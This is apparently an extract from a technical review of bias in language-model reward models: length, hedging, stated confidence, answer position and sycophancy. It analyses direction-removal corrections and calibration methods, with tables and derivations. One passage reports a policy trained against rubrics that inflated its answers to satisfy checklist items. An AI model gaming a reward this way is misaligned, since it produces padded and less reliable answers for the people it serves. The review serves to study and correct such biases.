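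| Model style | 0.732 → 0.537 | 0.659 → 0.536 | 0.669 → 0.621 | 0.723 → 0.535 | 0.850 → 0.534 |
| Wrong versus right agreement | 0.491 → 0.534 | 0.606 → 0.378 | 0.613 → 0.489 | 0.771 → 0.455 | 0.566 → 0.511 |

Fein and colleagues conclude that the division reflects how the models represent the biases, and not only whether the correction works. The table doesn't support this well.

For a yes/no label, deleting the difference of means makes a fall to chance automatic on the same texts, but INLP deletes the classifier's direction instead. If both classes scatter in the same bell-shaped way with covariance $\Sigma$, Braun's formula for linear discriminant analysis gives that direction as $\Sigma^{-1}d$, where $d$ is the difference of means. The squared separation left for the second classifier is then

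$$D_2^2 = d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d - \frac{(d^\top\Sigma^{-2}d)^2}{d^\top\Sigma^{-3}d}, \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\big(D_2/\sqrt2\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is zero only if $\Sigma^{-1}d$ is parallel to $d$, so the fall isn't guaranteed. In practice, logistic regression software usually penalises large weights, and a stronger penalty brings the classifier's direction closer to the difference of means. How nearly automatic the fall was therefore depends partly on the classifier's settings.

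A bias with two directions can produce the same fall in AUC. If the bias shifts one context by (0, 3) and the other by (3, 0), with random scatter that has a standard deviation of 1 on both axes, removing one direction lowers the AUC from 0.93 to 0.5, although both contexts are still biased. The AUC for uncertainty in Skywork-Qwen-8B fell from 0.931 to 0.561, and the table alone isn't enough to tell the simple explanation from this one.

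The numbers also don't separate the two groups of biases. Fein and colleagues class style as resistant and position as correctable. Style started between 0.66 and 0.85 and ended between 0.53 and 0.62, and in the smallest Skywork model it went from 0.850 to 0.534. Position went from 0.642 to 0.516 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Given only these two Skywork results, a reader would more likely pick style as the bias with one clear direction. The position figures also come from the best of several splits, each comparing one option with the others, so they don't show that a single direction covers all the options.

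A strong signal survived only for length in the smallest Skywork model, where the AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.770. Even there, the signal shrank more than the AUC suggests. If the two groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.770 corresponds to a separation of about 1.0 standard deviations, while an AUC that rounds to 1.000 requires at least 4.7, so one removal eliminated more than three quarters of the separation. In the same model, the AUC for uncertainty fell from 1.000 to 0.516. The hedged pairs differed by one fixed sentence, while a language model had rewritten the long answers freely, which gave the classifier many more cues. The remaining length signal may therefore reflect the pairs as much as the reward model.

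The row on agreement measures something different from the others. For length, the classifier had to tell long answers from short ones, but for sycophancy it had to tell agreement with a wrong claim from agreement with a right one. The equivalent test for hedging would be telling hedged wrong answers from hedged right ones, and failing it wouldn't make hedging nonlinear. If a linear classifier can't separate the two kinds of agreement, their average hidden states are about the same, and any linear edit will change them alike on average. This is an entangled bias, and Fein and colleagues describe the two kinds in their table's caption as sharing "a common representational direction".

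This row may also depend on how well each reward model recognises right answers. Fein and colleagues measured how often each model sided with the user on questions that it answered correctly without a suggestion. In Skywork-Qwen-8B the rate was 72 percentage points higher for right suggestions than for wrong ones, while in DeBERTa it was 3 points lower. Ranking the five models by this difference gives the same order as ranking them by their first AUC. Two unrelated rankings of five models would match by chance once in 120 times. Skywork-Qwen-8B's AUC of 0.771 also means that its two kinds of agreement are partly separable, so a more selective correction may be able to use the difference between them.

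The one odd value is the 0.378 for AllenAI's model after removal, since a classifier shouldn't do worse than guessing. Fein and colleagues see such values as consistent with redundant encoding. Another possible cause is how the texts were split for training and testing. If the removal makes the class means equal over all texts, any difference that remains by chance in the training texts must be reversed in the test texts. A classifier that learns this difference will be wrong more often than right on the test texts. Repeating the procedure with a direction estimated only from training texts would show whether this is the cause.

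A more informative test would classify agreement against disagreement, delete the difference of means computed on the training pairs, and report the remaining preference on new pairs separately for each context.

### From test results to a decision

The tests on the final layer take so little compute that they can be run together. The overlap $w^\top p$ and the control pairs come first, because the other results mean little if the direction is wrong or irrelevant to the score. More than one result can apply to the same bias, for example when it has two directions and only one of them overlaps with quality.

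| Test | Result | Kind of bias | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control pairs and split halves | Control pairs differ as much along the direction, or the halves disagree | Unknown, because the direction is unreliable | Write better pairs or more of them |
| Overlap with the head | Near zero, and no gap in any context | No bias in the score | Leave the model alone |
| Singular values and removal across datasets | One value stands out, and each dataset's direction removes the other's gap | One direction | Remove the difference of means |
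| The same | Several values stand out, and a gap remains in the other dataset | Multi-directional | Remove the leading directions together and recheck quality |
| Predicted margin loss | Many quality pairs reverse, or a few that matter | Entangled | Remove less, or use an eraser that protects the quality signal |
| Two-by-two design | The gaps after removal favour plain right and hedged wrong answers | Dependent on context, in a useful way | Remove the average direction and keep the rest |
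| The same | The gaps after removal point the other way | Dependent on context, in a harmful way | Use a correction that varies with the context |
| Average scores by level | Scores rise and fall after removal | Curved | Remove the few dimensions that contain the curve, or use a nonlinear correction |
| Nonlinear probe after erasure | The probe finds the feature, but scores are flat in every level and context | Any kind, with a harmless remainder | Keep the edit, and repeat the tests if the head is retrained |
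| Erasure at several layers | The gap returns after early edits but not after a final-layer edit | Rebuilt by later layers | Edit the final hidden state or the head |

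## Length

Length bias is the easiest bias to measure, because a script can count words, and researchers have proposed more corrections for it than for any other bias. But readers often want length.

### The same answer at two lengths

Fein and colleagues tested whether lengthening an answer without changing its correctness affects which answer a reward model scores higher. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempt each GSM8K problem 100 times, then kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then rewrote the correct solution at greater length (477 words). Accuracy is the share of problems on which a reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. The table gives accuracy before and after removing the difference of means between verbose and concise correct answers.

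| Reward model | Concise right answer (%) | Verbose right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length. It reached 83.7% on verbose answers because its scoring favoured long text. The fall to 46.6% is a success because the result now reflects the model's inability to mark maths.

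The four newer models have the opposite bias, and lengthening the right answer lowered their accuracy by 7.5 to 25 points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. Removing the direction recovered 19 of the 25 points in AllenAI's model and 10 of the 14 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, while accuracy on concise answers changed by less than a point. In Skywork-Llama-8B it recovered only 2 points, which was not statistically significant.

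All four newer models still did somewhat worse on verbose answers after the removal. Random variation can explain this without a second length direction. Removal brings the average score gap between verbose and concise versions to about zero, but each rewrite also shifts the score up or down at random, which widens the spread of margins and causes more mistakes. If the margins follow a bell curve, widening the spread by about a third would be enough to lower Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy from 75.3% to 69.8%.

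Fein and colleagues describe checking the original solutions for correctness but not the rewrites, and a small model that triples the length of a solution may introduce errors that deserve a lower score. The experiment also included no verbose wrong answers, so it can't show whether the corrected models would score one above a short right answer.

### Which way the bias points

The same reward model can appear biased toward or against long responses, depending on the measurement. The first column of figures below gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the right answer became verbose. The other columns give correlations between score and length before any correction, measured across all responses in RewardBench 2 and among 64 answers to the same prompt in AlpacaEval and in GSM8K.

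| Reward model | Verbose rewrite | RewardBench 2, all prompts together | AlpacaEval, same prompt | GSM8K, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |

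Only DeBERTa's length effect has the same sign throughout. AllenAI's model heavily penalised padded rewrites of maths solutions, but its scores rose very slightly with length among ordinary sampled solutions to the same questions. A language model told to triple a solution's length evidently produces a different kind of text than when it happens to write a longer solution.

The large correlations on RewardBench 2 are pooled, meaning that they compare answers to different prompts. For score $r$, length $L$ and prompt $x$, the covariance splits into two parts:

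$$\mathrm{Cov}(r, L) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{Cov}(r, L \mid x)]}_{\text{within prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_x(\mathbb{E}[r \mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[L \mid x])}_{\text{between prompts}}.$$

The between-prompt part is positive when prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high scores. It does not affect best-of-N selection or pairwise comparisons, because the competing answers share a prompt.

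Suppose a factual question has answers of 10 and 20 words that score 2 and 1, and an essay question has answers of 300 and 400 words that score 6 and 5. The shorter answer scores higher on both questions, but the pooled correlation between length and score is +0.91. Someone who trusted that correlation might subtract the pooled trend, about 0.011 points per word, which would more than double the longer essay's existing penalty, from 1 point to 2.1.

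This complicates the earlier transfer results. Removing the maths direction lowered DeBERTa's pooled correlation on RewardBench 2 but raised AllenAI's, and it raised the correlation in the three Skywork models by 0.01 to 0.04. AllenAI's increase could still be a repair, as Fein and colleagues believe, because a positive pooled correlation can coexist with a penalty within prompts. But AllenAI's accuracy on the benchmark fell from 79.8% to 77.9%, the largest drop among the newer models, which is evidence against a repair.

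### Choosing among 64 answers

Best-of-64 selection is a more realistic test because all the candidates answer the same prompt. Fein and colleagues tested their AlpacaEval directions, built from the longest and shortest sampled answers, on 512 new prompts. The average size of the within-prompt correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

They also compared the answers each corrected model selected with those the original selected, using the length-controlled win rate, a regression estimate of how often one set of answers would win if both sets were equally long. A rate of 50% means no difference. The corrected model's win rate was 54.4% for DeBERTa and between 51.5% and 51.8% for the three Skywork models.

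For AllenAI's model the rate was only 46.2%, significantly worse than with no correction, although the correlation had moved from −0.061 to −0.011 as intended. The most likely explanation is entanglement: a direction built from the longest and shortest answers can include some of what makes an answer good. Bringing the correlation near zero is therefore not enough. Computing the lost quality margin beforehand might have revealed the problem.

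On GSM8K, where answers can be checked without a judge, the average size of the within-question correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of selected answers that were right rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. No newer model changed by more than 0.2 points. Their correlations were already 0.03 or less, so there was little bias to remove.

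### Curved in length, straight in the hidden states

Scores often rise with length up to a point and then level off. Such a curve is nonlinear in the number of words, but it may still lie on a single direction in the hidden states. Suppose the hidden state of an answer of length $L$ is

$$h = h_0 + f(L)\,p,$$

where $h_0$ doesn't depend on length and $f$ can be any function. The score is then $w^\top h_0 + (w^\top p)\,f(L)$, apart from a constant, and removing $p$ deletes the whole of $f(L)$ whatever its shape.

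For example, suppose $f$ is 0.5 at 50 tokens and 1 at both 100 and 400 tokens, and $w^\top p = 2$. The length bonuses are then 1, 2 and 2, and removing $p$ makes all three zero. A penalty of 0.02 per token would also cancel the first two bonuses, but it would leave the 400-token answer with a net penalty of 6. Removing $p$ works at all three lengths because the model has already computed $f$, whereas using a length penalty requires choosing the shape of the curve in advance.

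Fein and colleagues plotted their corrections against length, which gives some evidence about $f$. Removing $p$ changes a score by $-(w^\top p)(p^\top h)$, so the plots show how the coordinate along $p$ varies with length, up to a constant factor. In Skywork-Llama-8B and the smallest Skywork model, the change grew roughly in proportion to length. In AllenAI's model, it was small up to about 2,000 characters and then grew, reaching as much as 20% of the reward. Whether the coordinate is nearly linear in length evidently depends on the model.

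Neither these plots nor the shape of the score curve shows whether length also moves the hidden state off the line, because hidden states on a bent path can still produce a straight score curve. Suppose short, medium and long answers have hidden states (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (2, 0), and the head is (1, 1). The scores are 0, 1 and 2, which rise in a straight line. The difference between long and short answers points along the first axis, and removing it leaves scores of 0, 0.5 and 0, so medium answers now have an advantage. The comparison of length groups described earlier would reveal this.

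### Subtracting the curve from the score

Other methods estimate the relation between score and length without changing the hidden states. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias for one answer, they fit a straight line to the scores of the answers closest to it in length, giving more weight to the closest. They then subtract the line's value at that answer's length from its score. Since each answer gets its own line, the estimate can follow any smooth curve. The method needs only scores and lengths, so it works without access to the model's weights. It calibrates 300,000 answers in about 30 seconds on one processor.

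Across 33 reward models, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, by 2.9 points on average. But Huang and colleagues assume that long and short answers are equally good on average, and on this benchmark the shorter answer is correct 60% of the time. Accuracy improved most when they subtracted 1.4 times the estimated curve, which penalizes length outright. Part of the 2.9-point gain probably comes from shorter answers being correct more often on this benchmark.

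The calibration is weak in best-of-N selection because it removes the pooled relation between length and score rather than the relation within each prompt. When Fein and colleagues applied it to their AlpacaEval candidates, the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but the within-prompt correlation averaged 0.116 in size, slightly worse than the 0.10 with no correction. In the smallest Skywork model, the within-prompt correlation went from +0.088 to −0.228. The method removed the between-prompt part by penalizing length within prompts, as in the essay example. On GSM8K, the calibration lowered the accuracy of AllenAI's selections from 71.5% to 67.9%. A natural fix would be to subtract each prompt's average score and length before fitting the curve.

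Strongly biased reward models can still benefit from calibration. Huang and colleagues used FsfairX, an older Llama-based reward model, to label answers for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers. Calibrating the labels raised the length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3 policy from 41.8% to 51.4% and shortened its average answer from 2,404 to 1,867 characters.

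*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports a similar experiment with more mixed results. The length-controlled win rate rose from 37.8% to 43.1%, but the ordinary win rate fell from 49.7% to 47.1%. FsfairX chose the longer answer in 63% of training pairs before calibration and 42% afterwards. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies style and correctness separately, its accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% when the better answer was more elaborately styled, and rose from 49.8% to 80.1% when the better answer was plainer. The bias became smaller but reversed direction, and overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

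Shinoda and colleagues instead propose a correction inside the model. They look for individual neurons whose activity tracks length or one of four other surface features, and set those neurons to their median values. They found most of these neurons in early layers. The method avoids overcorrection, but in FsfairX this is largely because it changes very little. Accuracy on pairs where the better answer is shorter went from 77.9% to 78.0%, compared with 86.0% with calibration.

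FiMi-RM, a method by Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, builds the curve into training. After training an ordinary reward model, they train a small network to predict its scores from length alone. They then continue training the reward model with an added penalty,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + |\rho(r, \hat r)|,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual comparison loss and $\rho$ is the correlation, within a batch of training examples, between the reward $r$ and the network's prediction $\hat r$. The two models take turns, so the small network keeps finding whatever dependence on length is left. The fitted curve rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped.

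For a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B, the correction lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where annotators had chosen the longer answer and raised it from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where they had chosen the shorter one. Overall accuracy barely changed. In best-of-8 selection, the corrected model's length-controlled win rate against the starting policy was 72.6%, compared with 68.3% for the uncorrected model and 71.4% for ODIN, an earlier method that trains separate outputs for length and quality and assumes a straight-line relation. Allowing for a curve thus added little with this model. It added more with Gemma2-9B, where the win rate was 66.7% for the corrected model, 62.9% for the uncorrected model and 63.5% for ODIN.

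The bend at 100 tokens has limited relevance for long answers, because the answers selected in these tests averaged only 115 to 179 tokens. A batch also mixes prompts, so the penalty acts on a correlation pooled across them and could overshoot within prompts, as calibration does. Zhao and colleagues did not compare FiMi-RM with removing a direction, which needs no retraining. Their curve is not an argument against removing a direction, because it describes how the score changes with length, not how the hidden states change.

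### How much of the preference is deserved

All these methods aim for scores that don't depend on length, but people's preferences do. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the quality of an answer into desirability, which covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information it contains. They had GPT-4 write ordinary, concise and detailed answers to the AlpacaEval prompts and asked people to compare them. Against the ordinary answers, the detailed ones won 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8%. Against reference answers of similar length, the detailed answers won 56.0% of the time and the concise ones 29.6%.

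About half of the advantage of detailed answers disappears when lengths match. Not all of that half is bias, because a longer reference answer also contains more information. Length without added information doesn't seem to help an answer. When GPT-4 was the judge, an answer pasted three times in a row lost to the single copy more often than it won.

Hu and colleagues also scored the three kinds of answer with ten reward models. Every model ranked detailed answers first and concise ones last, with average scores of 4.1, 3.2 and 1.2. They regard this as length bias, but people ranked the answers in the same order, so the gaps between scores are more informative than the ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the average gaps imply that ordinary answers should beat concise ones 89% of the time, the same rate as in human judgments, and that detailed answers should beat ordinary ones 70% of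 the time, against 62% in human judgments. This comparison is rough because the ten models use different scales. It suggests that the bias lies in the extra score for detailed answers over ordinary ones, while the low scores for concise answers match human preferences.

The deserved part of the preference for length also varies with the prompt and the grading. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy trained against checklists of desirable content, whose answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The paper found that longer answers satisfied more of the items that ask for something to be present, but length had almost no relation to whether answers satisfied items that ask for something to be absent. Longer answers also made more claims that could be wrong.

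For questions with checkable answers, *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sets the sign of the length term question by question:

$$r = y + d(q)\,\frac{L}{L_{\max}}.$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $d(q)$ is +1 if longer reasoning was more accurate on question $q$, −1 if shorter reasoning was, and 0 if there was no difference. The length term never exceeds 1 in size, so a right answer can't score below a wrong one. No fixed direction with a fixed strength can reproduce this rule, because the rule rewards length on some questions and penalises it on others.

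### When removing a length direction is worthwhile

Removing one direction can largely correct length bias, but the benefit depends on how biased the reward model is on the prompts where it will be used. DeBERTa improved clearly, while the Skywork models gained one or two points of win rate on open-ended prompts and nothing on maths. If the within-prompt correlation between length and score is already close to zero and padding an answer doesn't change its score, it is best to leave the reward model uncorrected.

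If there is a bias to remove, the direction should come from prompts like those in the intended use. It should contrast an answer with the same answer plus padding, so that the edit doesn't also reduce the reward for information. AllenAI's model shows this risk, and a drop in accuracy on quality pairs is a reason to lower the strength $\alpha$ or abandon the edit. Leftover traces of length matter less. In the smallest Skywork model, removing one direction more than halved the within-prompt correlation and improved the model's selections, even though a classifier could still detect length afterwards. A length penalty or calibration remains useful when only the scores are available, as long as it is fitted to differences within prompts. In training, though, penalising length can shift the policy towards other biases, such as overconfidence.

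## Expressed confidence and answer position

An answer can express doubt with a hedging phrase, such as "I'm not entirely sure", or with a stated level, such as "confidence: low". Either can differ from the answering model's actual uncertainty. One can estimate that uncertainty by sampling several answers to the same question and checking how often they agree. A reward model receives only the text, so its score can depend on the phrase and the stated level but not directly on the answering model's actual uncertainty.

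### Why confident answers score higher

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores, unrelated to quality, to answers from RewardBench. High scores ranged from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3. Given two copies of the same answer, reward models consistently preferred the one with the higher score, whether annotators had chosen or rejected that answer.

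Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets rarely contain prompts that ask for a confidence score. A reward model therefore gets little training in judging whether the stated confidence fits the answer. Its preference for high confidence scores may carry over from ordinary comparisons, where annotators slightly favour text without hedges.

Leng and colleagues tested whether the reward model causes overconfidence in the policy by fine-tuning a reward model to reward high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. They then trained policies with the original and the corrected reward model on the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. A Llama 3 policy that answered directly had a lower error on all six test sets when trained with the corrected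 reward model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the error fell from 0.222 to 0.121 while accuracy stayed at about 77%. Other training choices, such as the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues used, can also produce overconfidence.

Reward models may differ in whether they favour or penalise confident wording. In Nadaf's tests, ArmoRM rewarded it, as Leng and colleagues also found, while an older Skywork model penalised it. He used only two pairs, which is too few to generalise about Skywork models but is a reason to check the sign of the bias in each model.

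### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues built their hedging direction from answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They wanted plain right answers to score highest, followed by hedged right, hedged wrong and plain wrong ones. They tested this ranking on GSM8K, PlausibleQA, BigBench and MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The table gives results before and after removing the direction at full strength. The penalty is the accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged. The last two columns show how often a plain right answer outscored a hedged right one, first on questions where the reward model ranked the plain answers correctly and then on those where it did not. All percentages are simple averages over the four datasets.

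| Reward model | Hedging penalty (points) | Hedged wrong beats plain wrong (%) | Plain right beats hedged right, ranked correctly (%) | Plain right beats hedged right, ranked wrongly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | 34 → 46 | 70 → 59 | 54 → 40 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 5 → 60 | 99 → 63 | 91 → 39 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 13 → 64 | 97 → 68 | 92 → 48 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 26 → 70 | 95 → 72 | 74 → 33 |
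| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 5 → 60 | 98 → 65 | 94 → 39 |

The penalty nearly disappeared in the four newer models, and their accuracy on plain answers barely changed. Judging from the figures, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy was about 73% both before and after.

The removal also weakens the preference for plain right answers, which should rank above hedged ones. On questions that the four newer models ranked correctly, they had almost always scored the plain right answer above the hedged one. After the removal, they did so in only 55% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

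On average, corrected models prefer the hedged version when they rank the plain answers wrongly. Fein and colleagues write that every corrected model does this, but there are two exceptions on GSM8K. Skywork-Qwen-8B still preferred the plain version in 60.8% of such cases, and Skywork-Llama-8B was almost evenly split at 50.8%.

The last two columns differ much more after the removal than before, by 19 to 38 points. Most of this dependence on correctness was probably there before the removal, but a large penalty on every hedge hid it. If the effect of hedging on the score follows a bell curve, the two groups of questions were about 0.64 standard deviations apart before the removal and 0.66 after, averaged over the five models.

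Removing one direction gives every hedged answer roughly the same bonus. Because the groups are only 0.66 standard deviations apart, no uniform bonus can produce the desired preference in more than about 63% of cases in both groups at once. The actual averages were 65% for preferring plain answers and 60% for preferring hedged ones, so changing the strength $\alpha$ would mostly raise one average while lowering the other. Doing better requires a correction that depends on whether the answer is right, such as the fine-tuning by Leng and colleagues.

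Even a modest dependence on correctness can give a policy better incentives. In the earlier example, removal turned penalties of 3 points for hedging a right answer and 1 point for hedging a wrong one into a 1-point penalty and a 1-point bonus. Before the removal, hedging never pays, however unsure the policy is. Afterwards, if the policy's chance of being right is $c$, hedging changes its expected score by

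$$(1-c) - c = 1 - 2c,$$

so it pays whenever the answer is more likely wrong than right. This assumes that the reward model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

The test answers used the same hedging sentence as the pairs used to derive the direction, so a penalty close to zero was expected. RewardBench 2 is a harder test because its responses express doubt in different words. Fein and colleagues collected 257 cases in which the correction changed the preferred response, and had GPT-5.1 rate each response's expressed uncertainty from 1 to 10. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40. The direction therefore also responds to other expressions of doubt, though the difference is small.

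### Shrinking score gaps

Removing the hedging direction can also eliminate most of the score gap between good (chosen) and bad (rejected) responses. The table gives the average gap on RewardBench 2.

| Reward model | No removal | Hedging removed | Position removed | Hedging, position and length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 3.65 | 3.03 | 3.52 | 2.95 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 10.68 | 7.64 | 6.94 | 5.52 |
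| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 2.81 | 2.95 | 2.76 | 2.54 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 20.22 | 5.23 | 11.86 | 5.00 |

In Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap fell from 20.2 to 5.2, almost entirely because the average score of chosen responses dropped from 18.1 to 3.3. Accuracy barely changed, from 89.4% to 89.3%. The hedging direction must have carried much of the quality signal, while the rest of the hidden state contained enough of it to rank responses almost as well.

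The hedging and position directions also overlap. Removing hedging, position and length separately reduced Skywork-Llama-8B's gap by 15.0, 8.4 and 0.4 points. If the directions were at right angles, removing them together would have reduced it by 23.7 points, more than the entire gap, but the actual reduction was 15.2. A hedging phrase and the order of a list have little in common, so the shared part may be a general signal of how good an answer is.

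A smaller gap isn't necessarily harmful. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.2 still gives the better response a more than 99% chance of winning. Before training a policy, one would again have to rescale the scores, here by a factor of about four. Rescaling restores the average gap but not the relative sizes of the gaps, which change when some pairs lose more than others. AllenAI's model, whose gap grew slightly, doesn't need rescaling.

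### Stated confidence levels

The earlier results on removal strength came from a test of stated confidence. For each right answer, Fein and colleagues took the confidence level ("low", "medium" or "high") that the reward model scored highest and correlated it with whether the model ranked that answer first. They built a direction for each level and removed all three together. The table gives the correlations for all five models.

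| Reward model | No removal | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full removal doubled the correlation in both Skywork-Qwen models and cut it by more than half in the two Llama-based ones, probably because the directions are entangled with correctness to different degrees. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, they seem to carry mainly a preference for high confidence that hides a useful dependence on correctness. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the preferred confidence level already followed correctness fairly well, and the directions seem to carry part of that information. These two models share a training pipeline and differ in their base model,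 so a removal strength that works for one model may not work for a similar one.

At a removal strength of 1.5, the correlation between the preferred confidence level and correctness was close to zero in every model. Removing too much turns a bonus for high confidence into a penalty, so the model may prefer the same low level on almost every question. The preferred level then varies too little to correlate with correctness. A strong bias can have the same effect before any removal, making the model look uninformative. Reporting how often each level is preferred, alongside the correlation, would distinguish a model that has lost the information from one whose bias hides it.

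### Uncertainty directions in language models

Adding one direction to a language model's hidden states can change how much doubt its text expresses. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave short factual questions from three datasets to a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They sampled several answers to each question and had a larger Llama model rate the doubt expressed in each answer. To get the direction, they took the average hidden state at the last token of the questions with the most doubtful answers and subtracted the same average for the questions with the surest answers.

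Adding the direction increased the doubt expressed in all three models' answers, and subtracting it reduced that doubt. A direction built from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, also worked on the other two datasets. Ji and colleagues conclude that a single direction governs expressed doubt. The steering results show that one direction is enough to change expressed doubt, but other directions could affect it too. To rule them out, one would have to project this direction out and find that expressed doubt no longer varied. The two groups also contain different questions, so the direction may partly encode how obscure a question is.

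Expressed doubt matched actual uncertainty only loosely. Ji and colleagues measured actual uncertainty by semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and computes

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers with meaning $k$. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing. In the Llama model, its correlation with expressed doubt was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. Part of the weak correlation comes from the measure. If a model answers "I don't know" every time, it expresses strong doubt but has an entropy of zero, and the Llama model refused 43% of the PopQA questions.

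Ji and colleagues then used the direction to reduce confident wrong answers. When semantic entropy exceeded expressed doubt, they added the direction in proportion to the difference. On average, confident wrong answers from the Llama model fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of responses. Right answers also fell, from 48.5% to 46.4%, and refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%.

Random vectors of similar size, used as a control, also reduced confident wrong answers, but by less than the uncertainty direction did. On TriviaQA, confident wrong answers fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with random vectors and to 19.0% with the uncertainty direction. On NQ-Open, they fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random vectors and to 26.2% with the uncertainty direction. Across all three datasets, random vectors achieved about 43% of the improvement, so the direction matters, but disturbing the model on questions it is likely to get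 wrong also helps.

Later work studied confidence that a model states as a number. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated separate directions for calibration and for stated confidence. Steering along the stated-confidence direction changed the number roughly in proportion to the steering strength. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that steering worked at a token next to the answer, before the model states its confidence, and was most effective in layers 21 to 25 of a model with about 60 layers. The answers were only a few tokens long and contained no hedging words, so the steering direction can't simply represent hedging.

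After proposing an answer, a reasoning model can commit to it or backtrack and try again. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested whether steering along a direction for commitment also changes the model's stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 9. This steering changed stated confidence by less than 1 point on average, whatever the initial confidence. Steering downwards along a direction for stated confidence usually changed it by more than 2 points.

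These results make it unlikely that one "confidence direction" covers every way of expressing confidence, and reward models show signs of the same separation. In Nadaf's Skywork model, the confidence direction had a cosine of 0.261 with the reward head, and the hedging direction had about the same. If hedging were the opposite of confidence, the two cosines would have opposite signs. To correct both hedging and stated confidence in a reward model, it therefore makes sense to build a direction for each and check whether removing one direction changes the other bias.

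### Answer position

To measure position bias, Fein and colleagues put the correct answer in each position from A to D and recorded accuracy at each. The table gives the standard deviation of these four accuracies, in percentage points, before and after removing position directions.

| Dataset | DeBERTa | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
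| GSM8K | 27.7 → 4.3 | 17.2 → 16.0 | 7.8 → 6.4 | 10.8 → 7.9 | 7.6 → 7.7 |
| MMLU | 15.0 → 7.7 | 1.4 → 1.5 | 2.0 → 2.0 | 5.3 → 4.2 | 0.8 → 0.9 |
| PlausibleQA | 26.7 → 2.7 | 14.3 → 13.5 | 9.2 → 6.8 | 10.8 → 8.0 | 5.9 → 5.9 |
| BigBench | 19.8 → 10.9 | 6.1 → 6.9 | 2.4 → 2.2 | 6.1 → 7.5 | 3.8 → 3.8 |

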